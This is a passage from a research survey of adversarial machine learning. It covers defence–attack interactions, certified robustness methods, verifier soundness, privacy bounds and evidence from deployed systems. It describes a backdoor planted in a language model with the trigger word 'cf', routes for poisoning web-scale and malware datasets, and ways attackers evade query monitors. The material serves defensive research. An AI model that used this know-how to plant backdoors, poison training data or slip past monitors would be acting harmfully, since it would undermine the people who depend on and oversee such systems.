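The survey by Duddu and colleagues sorts pairings of defences and attacks into those where the defence increases the risk, those where it reduces the risk, and those nobody had studied. It is easy to mistake the unstudied pairings for safe ones. Whether a defence reduces a risk can also depend on the specific attack. For example, the survey cites researchers who designed poison specifically to lower the accuracy of adversarially trained models, although one might expect adversarial training to resist poison made from non-robust features.

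Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025), in *AMULET*, built a software library for testing such pairings. One of their experiments shows how the same pairing can look like a benefit or a failure. They planted a backdoor in a language model with three billion parameters, which they trained to judge whether film reviews were positive. The trigger was the meaningless word "cf". They compared private training, which isn't designed to stop backdoors, with ONION, a defence that deletes words a language model finds out of place. The table gives the backdoor's success rate:

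| Poisoned examples out of 67,349 | No defence | Private training, ε = 8 | Private training, ε = 1 | ONION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% | 7.9% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% | 8.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% | 8.1% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% | 8.3% |

With 67 poisoned examples, private training at ε = 8 stopped the backdoor more often than ONION did, and both had a clean accuracy of 94.2%. With 3,367, private training gave no useful protection. It limits the influence of each example, but thousands of examples that push the model in the same direction can still have a large combined effect. Private training lowered accuracy by at most 2.0 points at ε = 8 and 7.6 points at ε = 1, while ONION lowered it by about two points. ONION's consistent results may be partly due to the unusual trigger, since a natural phrase would be harder for it to detect.

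The other pairings gave less definite results:

| Defence | Attack | Effect on the attack | Effect on clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Inferring race or sex, census data | Changes of about 2 points, within normal variation | Rose by up to 1.7 points |
| Adversarial training | Copying the model, CIFAR-10 | Fidelity about 8 points higher at a training budget of 0.10 than at 0.03 | Only about 62% at the larger budget |
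| Outlier removal | Copying the model | No effect on fidelity | Fell as the developer removed more data |

The rise in fidelity suggests that adversarial training may make a model easier to copy. But the CIFAR-10 network at the larger budget had a robust accuracy of only about 19%, so it was hardly a successful defence. Waheed and colleagues say that stronger defences and newer networks need testing before anyone can tell whether the effect is general. They tested each defence separately, so their results don't show whether combining private training with ONION would give the benefits of both.

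## Mathematical guarantees and how they compare with measured accuracy

A better attack could lower any of the robust accuracies measured so far. A certificate doesn't have this weakness, because it is a proof that covers every attack within the budget. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and for which somebody has such a proof. Therefore:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under any attack

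An image without a certificate may still be robust, since failing to find a proof doesn't show that an attack exists.

### The gap for two networks

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, measured both limits for two CIFAR-10 networks with the same seven-layer design. They used ordinary adversarial training for the "teacher". For the "student" they used AD-CERT, their own method, which is meant to produce networks that are easier to verify. These are the results for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

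| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| Student | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

The student's true robust accuracy is known to within one percentage point, so even a perfect attack could barely lower the measured figure. The teacher's could be anywhere from about 0% to 42%. The lower bound is rough because the verification program tried only ten images and proved none of them robust within the limit of 1,000 seconds. A program that could prove up to about 30% of images might still fail on all ten. Adversarially trained networks have held up well in retests, so the teacher is probably more robust than the student, but nobody has proved it.

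The student's certificates come with a large loss of accuracy on clean images. A teacher trained for the smaller budget of 2/255 had 88.67% clean accuracy, and an undefended network of this design would probably do at least as well. If so, the student loses about 35 points of clean accuracy in exchange for a guaranteed 36% accuracy under attack. If an undefended network gets every attacked image wrong and all errors are equally harmful, the student makes fewer errors only when attackers have altered at least about half of all inputs. For the average adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, that threshold was about 12%.

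### How a program proves robustness

The simplest proofs use interval arithmetic. The program starts with the range of values that the budget allows for each pixel. It then calculates the range of values each unit in the first layer could take, and repeats this for each layer up to the class scores. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class, the prediction is certified.

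Interval arithmetic usually gives ranges that are too wide. If two units copy the same pixel, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and a third unit subtracts one copy from the other, the true result is always 0. But interval arithmetic treats the copies as independent and gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors build up from layer to layer.

A complete verifier gets exact answers by splitting the problem into cases. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. If a unit's input could be positive or negative, the verifier may have to consider both cases, and thirty such units can produce about a billion combinations. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of certified networks, complete verification is NP-complete for common ReLU networks, which rules it out for large networks when answers are needed quickly. Current verifiers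 combine approximate bounds with case splitting.

Training can make the proofs easier. Adversarial training lowers the loss that an attack finds, which is a lower limit on the worst possible loss. Interval training lowers an upper limit calculated from the ranges. AD-CERT minimises a weighted mixture of the two approaches:

(1 − α) × (mismatch between the student on attacked images and the teacher on clean ones) + α × (interval loss)

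On TinyImageNet, a dataset of small photographs, Melis and colleagues found that lowering α raised both clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then fell steeply. Someone who tuned α using only attacks would get a network that seemed more robust but could hardly be certified by the verifier.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network's layers at all. The program adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy with an ordinary classifier, and returns the most common answer. The noise is Gaussian, with a standard deviation of σ for each pixel value. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if the classifier gives the same answer for a share p of all possible noisy copies, and p is above one half, no change with an ℓ₂ size below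 R can alter the smoothed answer:

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, so the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The case of a flat boundary between "cat" and every other class shows why. If 90% of the noisy copies fall on the "cat" side, the original image is 1.28 standard deviations from the boundary, a distance of 0.64. An attacker who moves the image that distance straight towards the boundary leaves half the copies on each side, and "cat" loses its majority. Cohen and colleagues proved that a flat boundary is the worst case for a given p, and that nobody can guarantee a larger radius from p and σ alone.

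In practice, p has to be estimated:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies to guess the most common answer.
2. Classify 100,000 new copies and count how many give that answer.
3. Calculate a lower limit on p that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the limit is above one half, put it into the formula. Otherwise, give no certificate.

If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, the lower limit on p is about 89.7% and the radius falls only from 0.64 to 0.63. With only 100 copies, of which 90 agree, the limit is about 77.5% and the radius is 0.38. Even when all 100,000 copies agree, the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ. Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so the expected number of wrong certificates among 50,000 images is at most 50.

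Certifying an ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. *RRISE* (2026), which proposes a faster method, puts the total for ImageNet's 50,000 test images at more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. Predicting without a certificate needs far fewer noisy copies of the image. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier gave no answer for 12% of images because the vote was too close. An attacker may be able to make this happen much more often while staying inside the certified radius, which could be enough to disrupt a service.

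The noise also lowers clean accuracy. Cohen and colleagues trained their classifiers on noisy images so that they could recognise them at all, and chose the best σ for each radius on ImageNet:

| ℓ₂ radius | σ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

Later researchers reduced this drawback by cleaning each noisy copy with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise. The proof still holds because it makes no assumptions about the classifier, so the diffusion model and the classifier can be treated as a single classifier. However, the diffusion model sometimes misestimates the noise and produces an image unlike those the classifier was trained on. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against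 Covariate Shift*, train the classifier on the noise that causes the most harmful errors of this kind. They report the best certified accuracy yet for ℓ₂ changes on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

### Networks with a built-in limit

Lipschitz constants provide another kind of certificate, which doesn't require sampling. If a network has Lipschitz constant K, moving its input by a distance d changes its output by at most K × d. If "cat" leads by a margin m, and K applies to that margin, no input change smaller than m ÷ K can remove the lead.

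Multiplying the constants of the layers gives a limit for the whole network, but it can be far too high. Ten layers with a constant of 2 give 1,024, and a margin of 1 then guarantees a radius of less than 0.001. Designers therefore use layers that preserve distances, which keep the constant at 1. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, found a cheaper way to train such layers and built networks with up to two billion parameters. The table compares their results with other certified methods:

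| Dataset and budget | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | SortNet | 54.84% | 40.39% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ₂ 36/255 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ₂ 108/255 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet, ℓ₂ 36/255 | LipNeXt | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, ℓ₂ 1 | LipNeXt | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet, ℓ₂ 1 | Randomised smoothing (2019) | 57% | 37% |

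SortNet, an older, specialised Lipschitz network, still has the highest certified accuracy at 8/255 in the comparison by Melis and colleagues. That accuracy is about 35 points below the best AutoAttack result on RobustBench at the same budget. On ImageNet at radius 1, LipNeXt is also well behind the 2019 smoothed classifier, but LipNeXt's certificates have no chance of sampling error and don't take 100,000 classifications each.

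### Certifying a vote against poisoning

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, certify predictions against poisoned training data by letting separately trained models vote:

1. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of k parts, using only the example's own contents. For images, the rule adds up the pixel values.
2. The developer trains one model on each part.
3. Every model classifies the new input, and the answer with the most votes wins.

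Adding or removing one training example changes only one part, so it changes at most one vote. Suppose that 250 models produce 150 votes for "cat", 80 for "dog" and 20 for other classes. A poisoned example can at best turn one "cat" vote into a "dog" vote, which narrows the lead by two. The lead is 70, so 35 poisoned examples can produce a tie at 115 each. If ties go to "cat", the answer doesn't change:

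guaranteed number = (150 − 80) ÷ 2 = 35

If ties went to "dog", the number would be 34. Altering an existing example counts as removing it and adding another, which can affect two parts, so the same lead protects against only 17 altered examples.

Each example's assignment must not depend on the other examples. If the developer assigned examples to parts in rotation as they arrived, inserting one could move all the later ones to different parts. Training must be repeatable too, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples and fix the random seed. Otherwise a model's vote could change even though its own data hadn't.

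For at least half the test images, the prediction was guaranteed to survive the insertion or deletion of more than 500 training images on MNIST, but only nine on CIFAR-10. Nine is 0.018% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, whereas the unified benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues uses 500 poisoned images. Splitting the data makes the vote robust but leaves each model with little to learn from. With 250 parts, each CIFAR-10 model would get only 200 images.

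The guarantee is stronger when the attacker can change only labels. For this case, Levine and Feizi assign images to parts without looking at the labels, and train each model on all the images but only the labels in its own part. This raised the number of changed labels covered by the guarantee on CIFAR-10 to more than 300.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that partitioning comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee if its conjecture is true and the models learn from as few examples as possible. Larger guarantees would then mostly have to come from models that need less data.

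The certificate also covers backdoors, provided the trigger doesn't work on models trained without the poison (*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, 2023). The vote on an image with a sticker is then the same as it would have been after clean training. That vote may still be wrong if the sticker covers the only recognisable part of the image.

### A limit on damage after sanitisation

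Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, bounded the average damage that indiscriminate poison can do after a developer has filtered the training data. Suppose that the attacker adds poison equal to a share q of the clean data, and that F is the set of examples the filter would accept. Then, approximately:

test loss ≤ min over θ of [average clean loss of θ + q × (largest loss of θ on any example in F)]

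The argument works because training finds the parameters with the lowest total loss on the clean and poisoned data together, so any other θ has a total at least as high. The poison can add at most q times the largest loss in F to that total. Since losses are never negative, the loss on the clean data alone can't exceed the total.

For example, suppose q is 3% and some θ has an average clean loss of 0.10 and a loss of at most 5 on any accepted example. The worst average loss is then 0.10 + 0.03 × 5, or 0.25. An SVM's usual loss is at least 1 for every misclassified example, so no attacker could push the error rate above 25%.

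This holds only if the test data come from the same distribution as the clean training data, there is enough training data for the two losses to be close, and the filter discards few important clean examples. The formula also assumes that the attacker can't influence F. Steinhardt and his co-authors modelled this case with "oracle" filters, which use the true centre of each class. They also studied filters that estimate the centres from the poisoned data, where the attacker can try to change what the filter accepts. The clustered poison described earlier exploits the same weakness in other filters.

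The bound applies to average loss, so it doesn't protect any particular email. Deep Partition Aggregation protects individual predictions, regardless of where the test data come from.

### What differential privacy proves about membership

For membership inference, the guarantee comes from differentially private training. *That which we call private* (2019) gives the bound on any attacker's success as:

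true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

Here ε is the privacy parameter, not a perturbation budget, and δ is the small allowance in the guarantee. The bound follows because the attacker's answer "member" is one of the outcomes that the guarantee covers. The probability of that answer is the true-positive rate if the model trained on the record and the false-positive rate if it didn't. Leaving out δ, the bound allows these true-positive rates:

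| Privacy parameter | At 0.1% false positives | At 0.001% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 1 | 0.27% | 0.003% |
| ε = 4 | 5.5% | 0.055% |
| ε = 8 | no limit (298%) | 3.0% |

Differential privacy with ε = 1 guarantees that no attack with a 0.1% false-positive rate can identify more than about 0.27% of the training set's members, however many shadow models the attacker trains. At the same false-positive rate, the likelihood-ratio attack identified 8.4% of members on an undefended CIFAR-10 model. At ε = 8 the bound exceeds 100%, so it only limits attacks with much lower false-positive rates.

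### Changes outside the budget

A certificate covers only the changes in its threat model. Rotating a photograph slightly, or shifting it by one pixel, can change thousands of pixel values and take it far outside an ℓ₂ radius of 0.64, even though a person would hardly notice.

A certificate in one norm implies a weaker one in another. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 2.9/255 gives an ℓ₂ size of about 0.64, so the worked example also covers ℓ∞ attacks up to about 2.9/255, well below the usual 8/255. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so the same radius covers an ℓ∞ change of only 0.4/255, which is less than one brightness step in an ordinary image file.

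### Errors in verification software

A proof can also be wrong if the program that produces it has an error. One check is to attack the certified model, since accuracy below the certified figure would reveal a mistake. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports such a check with AutoAttack, and accuracy stayed above the certified figure at every budget. But the check can miss a false certificate if the attack fails to find an input that disproves it.

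In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested verifiers on errors they had planted. They trained small networks to misclassify one chosen point near the edge of each permitted region, and trained them adversarially to resist attacks elsewhere in the region. They kept only the planted errors that neither AutoAttack nor PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps found. This left 206 hidden errors in 26 networks, and any verifier that certified a region containing one of them had to be wrong.

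Three well-known verifiers wrongly certified some of the regions. The 2023 version of Marabou did so for 29, and α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each did so for ten in one of their two modes. The errors in the last two came from a bug in a shared software package, which treated the windows in an average-pooling layer as if they were always as wide as the step from one window to the next. The package's developers have fixed the bug. The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown, but its 2024 version made none on the networks it could handle.

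Melis and colleagues also used α,β-CROWN, but Zhou and colleagues found no false claims on plain convolutional ReLU networks. Zhou and colleagues' results therefore give no particular reason to doubt the student's 35.84%, though they don't rule out other bugs in the program.

An international competition for verifiers has since adopted the test. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every SoundnessBench problem had a planted error, so a program could pass by never certifying anything. Zhou and colleagues had included ordinary problems in the original benchmark to prevent this. The 2026 edition added a residual network, which has shortcuts between layers, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026).

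### When measured protection exceeds the proof

Ranking defences by certified accuracy favours networks that are easy to verify, which may not be the most robust ones. Melis and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with AD-CERT and a rival method, CC-DIST, using the same teacher and the same verifier. At an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, the results were:

| Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
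|---|---|---|---|
| AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.20% | 68.38% |
| CC-DIST | 81.04% | 59.80% | 69.97% |

AD-CERT leads by five points on certified accuracy, and CC-DIST leads by one or two points on the other measures. We can't tell which network is more robust because their ranges of possible robust accuracy overlap. AD-CERT is the better choice for an owner who needs a guarantee, but one who only needs resistance to known attacks might prefer CC-DIST.

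The gap between guaranteed and measured protection can be much wider for privacy. In tests by Aerni and colleagues, differentially private training did best even at settings that gave no useful guarantee. One reason is that the guarantee has to hold even against an attacker who knows every other record in the training set.

*Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference Attacks?* (2024) examines a weaker standard, in which the training set is a random half of a larger pool and the attacker doesn't know which half. It proves that some methods give such an attacker at most a two-thirds chance of correctly guessing whether any given record was in the training set, even though those methods don't satisfy differential privacy for any finite ε. That limit depends on the random split, so it wouldn't protect a record if the attacker already knew most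 of the others.

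## Evidence from deployed systems and from practitioners

The measurements and proofs so far concern hypothetical attackers. Real spammers and fraudsters may know less, spend less or find an easier way to attack. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*, found 88 papers on attacks and defences at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only 20% included experiments on a real machine-learning system.

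### Phishing pages that confused a commercial detector

Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. In August 2022 it held more than 1,600 reports, but a search for "evasion" returned only two and a search for "adversarial machine learning" returned six. These low counts are weak evidence that attacks are rare, because a company may not notice a successful attack and has little reason to publicise one.

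The researchers then turned to a security company whose detector uses image classifiers to recognise phishing pages, which imitate a trusted website to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector was unsure about 9,174 pages aimed at the 40 most targeted web domains, and passed them to human analysts. Two of the researchers looked through these pages for signs of deliberate evasion and stopped at 100 examples, after 4,600 pages. The other pages had confused the detector because they looked unlike its training data, for instance because a brand had a new logo. The 100 evasive pages used these tactics, sometimes several at once:

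| Tactic | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Duplicate forms or a grid of images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" text | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

Phishers have altered images for decades to stop software from reading the text in them. They can do this without computing gradients, and cropping a logo changes an image far more than the ε = 8/255 allowed on the leaderboards. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2024) reports tests on 451,000 real phishing sites, where the detectors' failures also suggested that phishers were using fairly simple strategies.

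Nobody can know for certain how an attacker made a page without asking the attacker. In a 2023 talk, Apruzzese and colleagues said of whether real attackers compute gradients, "We cannot prove it (yet)". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites their paper when stating that there is a lack of evidence that anyone has used gradients to evade intrusion detection.

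More seriously, the researchers looked only at pages the detector was unsure about. If an attack made the detector confident that a page was legitimate, the page would never have reached the analysts. Gradient attacks often produce such confident errors, so the researchers could have missed the attacks they were looking for. The study also covers only one company's detector in one month.

The attacker's access also makes a large difference in the laboratory. Yuan, Apruzzese and Conti (2022), in *Multi-SpacePhish*, found that their most realistic attacks had no statistically significant effect on some phishing detectors. Attacks that changed both the web page and the features a detector calculates from it could reduce the detection rate from 95% to 0%, but outsiders don't normally control those features directly.

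### One classifier among several safeguards

A deployed classifier is usually part of a larger system. Apruzzese and colleagues describe four layers in Facebook's defences against spam. They check whether an action is automated, whether the account is fake or stolen, whether it behaves unlike a normal user, and finally whether the content breaks the rules. Image and text classifiers of the kind researchers attack are used mainly in the final layer. Blocked spammers usually can't tell which layer stopped them, so they learn little from each attempt.

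Suppose that the earlier layers stop 95% of spam, and that an evasion attack reduces the final classifier's accuracy on spam from 96% to 30%. The share of all spam that gets through rises from 0.2% to 3.5%. A test of the classifier alone would show a drop of 66 percentage points in accuracy on spam. The whole system's accuracy on spam would drop by only 3.3 points, but users would receive 17.5 times as much spam. Even more would get through if the spammers who can get past the earlier layers are also the best at disguising their content.

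The number of queries is also a poor measure of how much effort an attack takes. In a 2021 competition, contestants had to disguise ten phishing pages to evade seven detectors. Four teams succeeded completely, with 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winning team of two people used the fewest queries but took 42 days, while the person who used 608 took 12 days.

### How visible an attacker's preparations are

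In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers neglect reconnaissance, the stage in which an attacker gathers information about the target. They simulated it with two CIFAR-10 networks, one trained normally and one adversarially. When nobody monitored the queries, PGD needed an average of 7 queries to fool the normally trained network and 21 to fool the adversarially trained one. The black-box Square Attack needed 63 and 72, respectively.

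Successive queries in these attacks are nearly identical. The researchers therefore added a monitor that remembers the last 50 inputs and raises an alarm if a new one closely resembles any of them. The attacker now had to fool the network before the alarm went off. The table gives his successes in 100 trials for three ways of measuring resemblance:

| Monitor | PGD, normal network | PGD, adversarially trained | Square Attack, normal network | Square Attack, adversarially trained |
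|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Largest pixel difference | 35 | 6 | 34 | 24 |
| Locality-sensitive hashing | 49 | 13 | 17 | 8 |
| Blacklight | 41 | 7 | 24 | 13 |

Adversarial training and monitoring work well together here, because a more robust network forces the attacker to make more attempts, and each attempt may set off the alarm. But the attack successes can't be compared directly with robust accuracy. The adversarially trained network kept 51.59% accuracy against PGD at ε = 8/255 in a separate test, but PGD eventually succeeded in all 100 unmonitored trials, probably because the repeated attempts let the total change grow beyond the budget.

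An attacker can hide malicious queries among harmless ones. With 35 harmless rounds between attempts, PGD's successes against Blacklight and the adversarially trained network rose from 7 to 25. With longer gaps, nearly every attack succeeded because the monitor no longer stored the earlier attempts. An attack of seven rounds would then need roughly 300 extra queries. Many attackers could manage that, but the extra queries give the operator more time to react, and an attacker who underestimates how long the monitor stores queries will set off the alarm.

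Blacklight raised no false alarms on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, 117,577 photographs of landmarks or 4,890 voice commands, but these collections mostly contain distinct items. Real customers may upload a photograph twice or send consecutive frames of a video, so a deployed service could have more false alarms.

Monitoring also can't detect an attack that someone prepares on their own computer. Eykholt and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a substitute model using ordinary-looking queries. They also describe a server misconfiguration that exposed source code and credentials belonging to Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company. An intruder could have used these to obtain the company's models.

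Their examples include one real crime, a tax fraud in China in 2018. Two fraudsters used photographs and a deepfake app to create lifelike faces, then fed them to a facial-recognition system through a phone modified to bypass its camera. They fooled the model through repeated attempts, so limiting these might have helped as much as making the model more robust.

### Buying part of a training set

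Most poisoning experiments assume the attacker controls some of the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) investigated whether an outsider could get that control. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, so each developer downloads the images separately. If an image's domain name expires, anyone can buy it and put a different image at the same address.

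In May and August 2022, the researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as available if all four lookups failed and a registrar offered it for sale. For $1,000, an attacker could have bought enough domains to control at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. For $60, the attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images.

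Even the largest of these shares is below the 1% poison fraction in the benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues. But 40,000 images is a large number, and the attacks that Carlini and colleagues cite often need only 0.01% of the data. In those attacks, however, the attacker was assumed to control the captions as well as the images, and the buyer of an expired domain can't change the captions. The figures therefore measure how much data an attacker could reach but don't establish how much harm he could do with it.

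Datasets that copy Wikipedia are open to another attack. The official copying process goes through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can estimate when it will reach a certain article and change the text just before. The copy keeps the false text even if editors correct the live page within minutes, as they usually do.

In 2023 Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. The maintainers of six of the ten datasets they studied adopted their recommended fix, which is to publish a digital fingerprint of each image so that developers can reject altered files. This check also rejects images with harmless changes, such as resizing. For Wikipedia, they suggested randomising the order in which articles are copied or waiting for trusted editors to correct the text. These measures keep poisoned data out of the dataset, so they don't depend on detecting it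 afterwards from its statistical properties.

### Poisoning through antivirus labels

Developers of malware detectors often train them on files labelled by antivirus programs. Under the usual "label limit", an outsider who submits files cannot choose their labels. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the outsider may still be able to influence them. Antivirus programs often recognise malware by short sequences of bytes, while machine-learning detectors use broader properties of a file. A small change to a file can therefore reverse its antivirus label while barely altering the properties the detector uses. Training on many such files teaches the detector the wrong label for the original.

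Yang and colleagues tested this on 13 antivirus programs and eight detectors, using about 241,000 Windows files. They chose 30 malicious and 30 harmless files as targets and added as many as 100 mislabelled variants of each to the training data. When all 13 programs supplied the labels, the detectors misclassified an average of 92.08% of the targets. Their average F1 score on clean files, which reflects both missed malware and false alarms, was 97.37%, compared with 97.43% without poisoning.

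The headline poison fraction of 0.06% is for a single target. The 92.08% figure comes from training sets in which the poison for all 60 targets made up about 3.7% of the data. In separate tests with one target at a time and a 0.06% poison fraction, all eight detectors misclassified the target, but the researchers tried only two files this way.

Six defences reduced the attack success rate only to between 82.14% and 86.67%. Five of them removed the most suspicious 5% of each class, enough to remove all the poison if they had identified it correctly. The sixth, Deep Partition Aggregation with five parts, guarantees protection against at most two inserted files even when all five models agree, so its failure against 100 variants isn't surprising.

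The researchers also submitted altered files to VirusTotal, a service that combines more than 70 antivirus programs. Dataset builders commonly label a file malicious if at least about ten of these programs flag it. The average number of programs that flagged the harmless files rose from 0 to 25.9, well above that threshold. For malware, the average fell from 52.4 to 29.4, so those files would still have been labelled malicious. The test is therefore much stronger evidence that attackers can make harmless software look malicious than that they can make malware look harmless.

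Yang and colleagues put the poison into the training data themselves, so they didn't show that a developer would collect the uploaded files or keep 100 near-identical variants. They recommended recording where each file came from and limiting the number or weight of similar files, but tested neither measure.

### What practitioners report

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 people who work with machine learning. In an anonymous questionnaire of 32 questions, they asked, among other things, whether anyone had already circumvented the respondent's AI systems, how likely an attack was in the next 12 months, and how relevant particular attacks were. They included an invented threat to check that respondents were answering carefully.

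Some respondents reported evasion and poisoning, but ordinary security problems such as stolen access and botnets were more common and caused more concern. Respondents often dismissed an attack because the way they used their model made it infeasible. Those who knew more about attacks on machine learning worried about them more. The researchers found no link between exposure to attacks and an organisation's size, its field or how long it had used machine learning.

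The sample probably overrepresents people interested in security. The researchers recruited through their own contacts and online groups, including one for users of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, and nine people declined because they knew too little or thought the topic irrelevant. Respondents tended to confuse attacks with accidental failures, so some reported incidents may not have been attacks. Other respondents may have suffered attacks without noticing.

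Earlier studies suggest that many developers weren't prepared for attacks on their models. Apruzzese and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of 28 companies, most of which didn't know how to respond to such attacks and worried mainly about poisoning. In a 2021 study, many developers admitted they had never thought about securing their models. These answers show what people knew and feared, which can differ greatly from their actual risk. They also predate the widespread use of chatbots, so they are poor evidence of what practitioners think now.

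### Why worst-case tests still matter

Eykholt and colleagues think that researchers demand too much of defences by assuming that attackers have unrealistic access. They counted 21 papers on evasion attacks and four on defences at two major security conferences in 2023, and worry that reviewers reject partial defences that would be useful in practice. The count doesn't establish that reviewers are the cause, since there may be fewer defences that work. But a monitor that catches most careless attackers can be worth having even if an expert could evade it.

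The main argument for worst-case tests is that attackers improve. Phishers blur logos because blurring still works, but they have a reason to try something else if a company fixes that weakness. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence has to withstand future attacks as well as existing ones. Attackers can also search systematically without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best, and a fixed list of known tricks might not cover this attack.

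The effort required may not hold attackers back for long. The head of AI at the security company Sophos said in 2022 that building a tool to produce varied attacks without an obvious common pattern was harder than calculating an evasive input. Once such a tool exists, others can use it without the same expertise. AI agents that can already break some published defences may reduce the effort further.

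To use the break-even attack rate, an owner needs to know how often to expect an attack. Worst-case tests don't measure this, and none of these studies reports it for a deployed system. Her own logs may be the best place to look, but she would have to check a random sample of the inputs her model accepted with confidence, as well as those it flagged.
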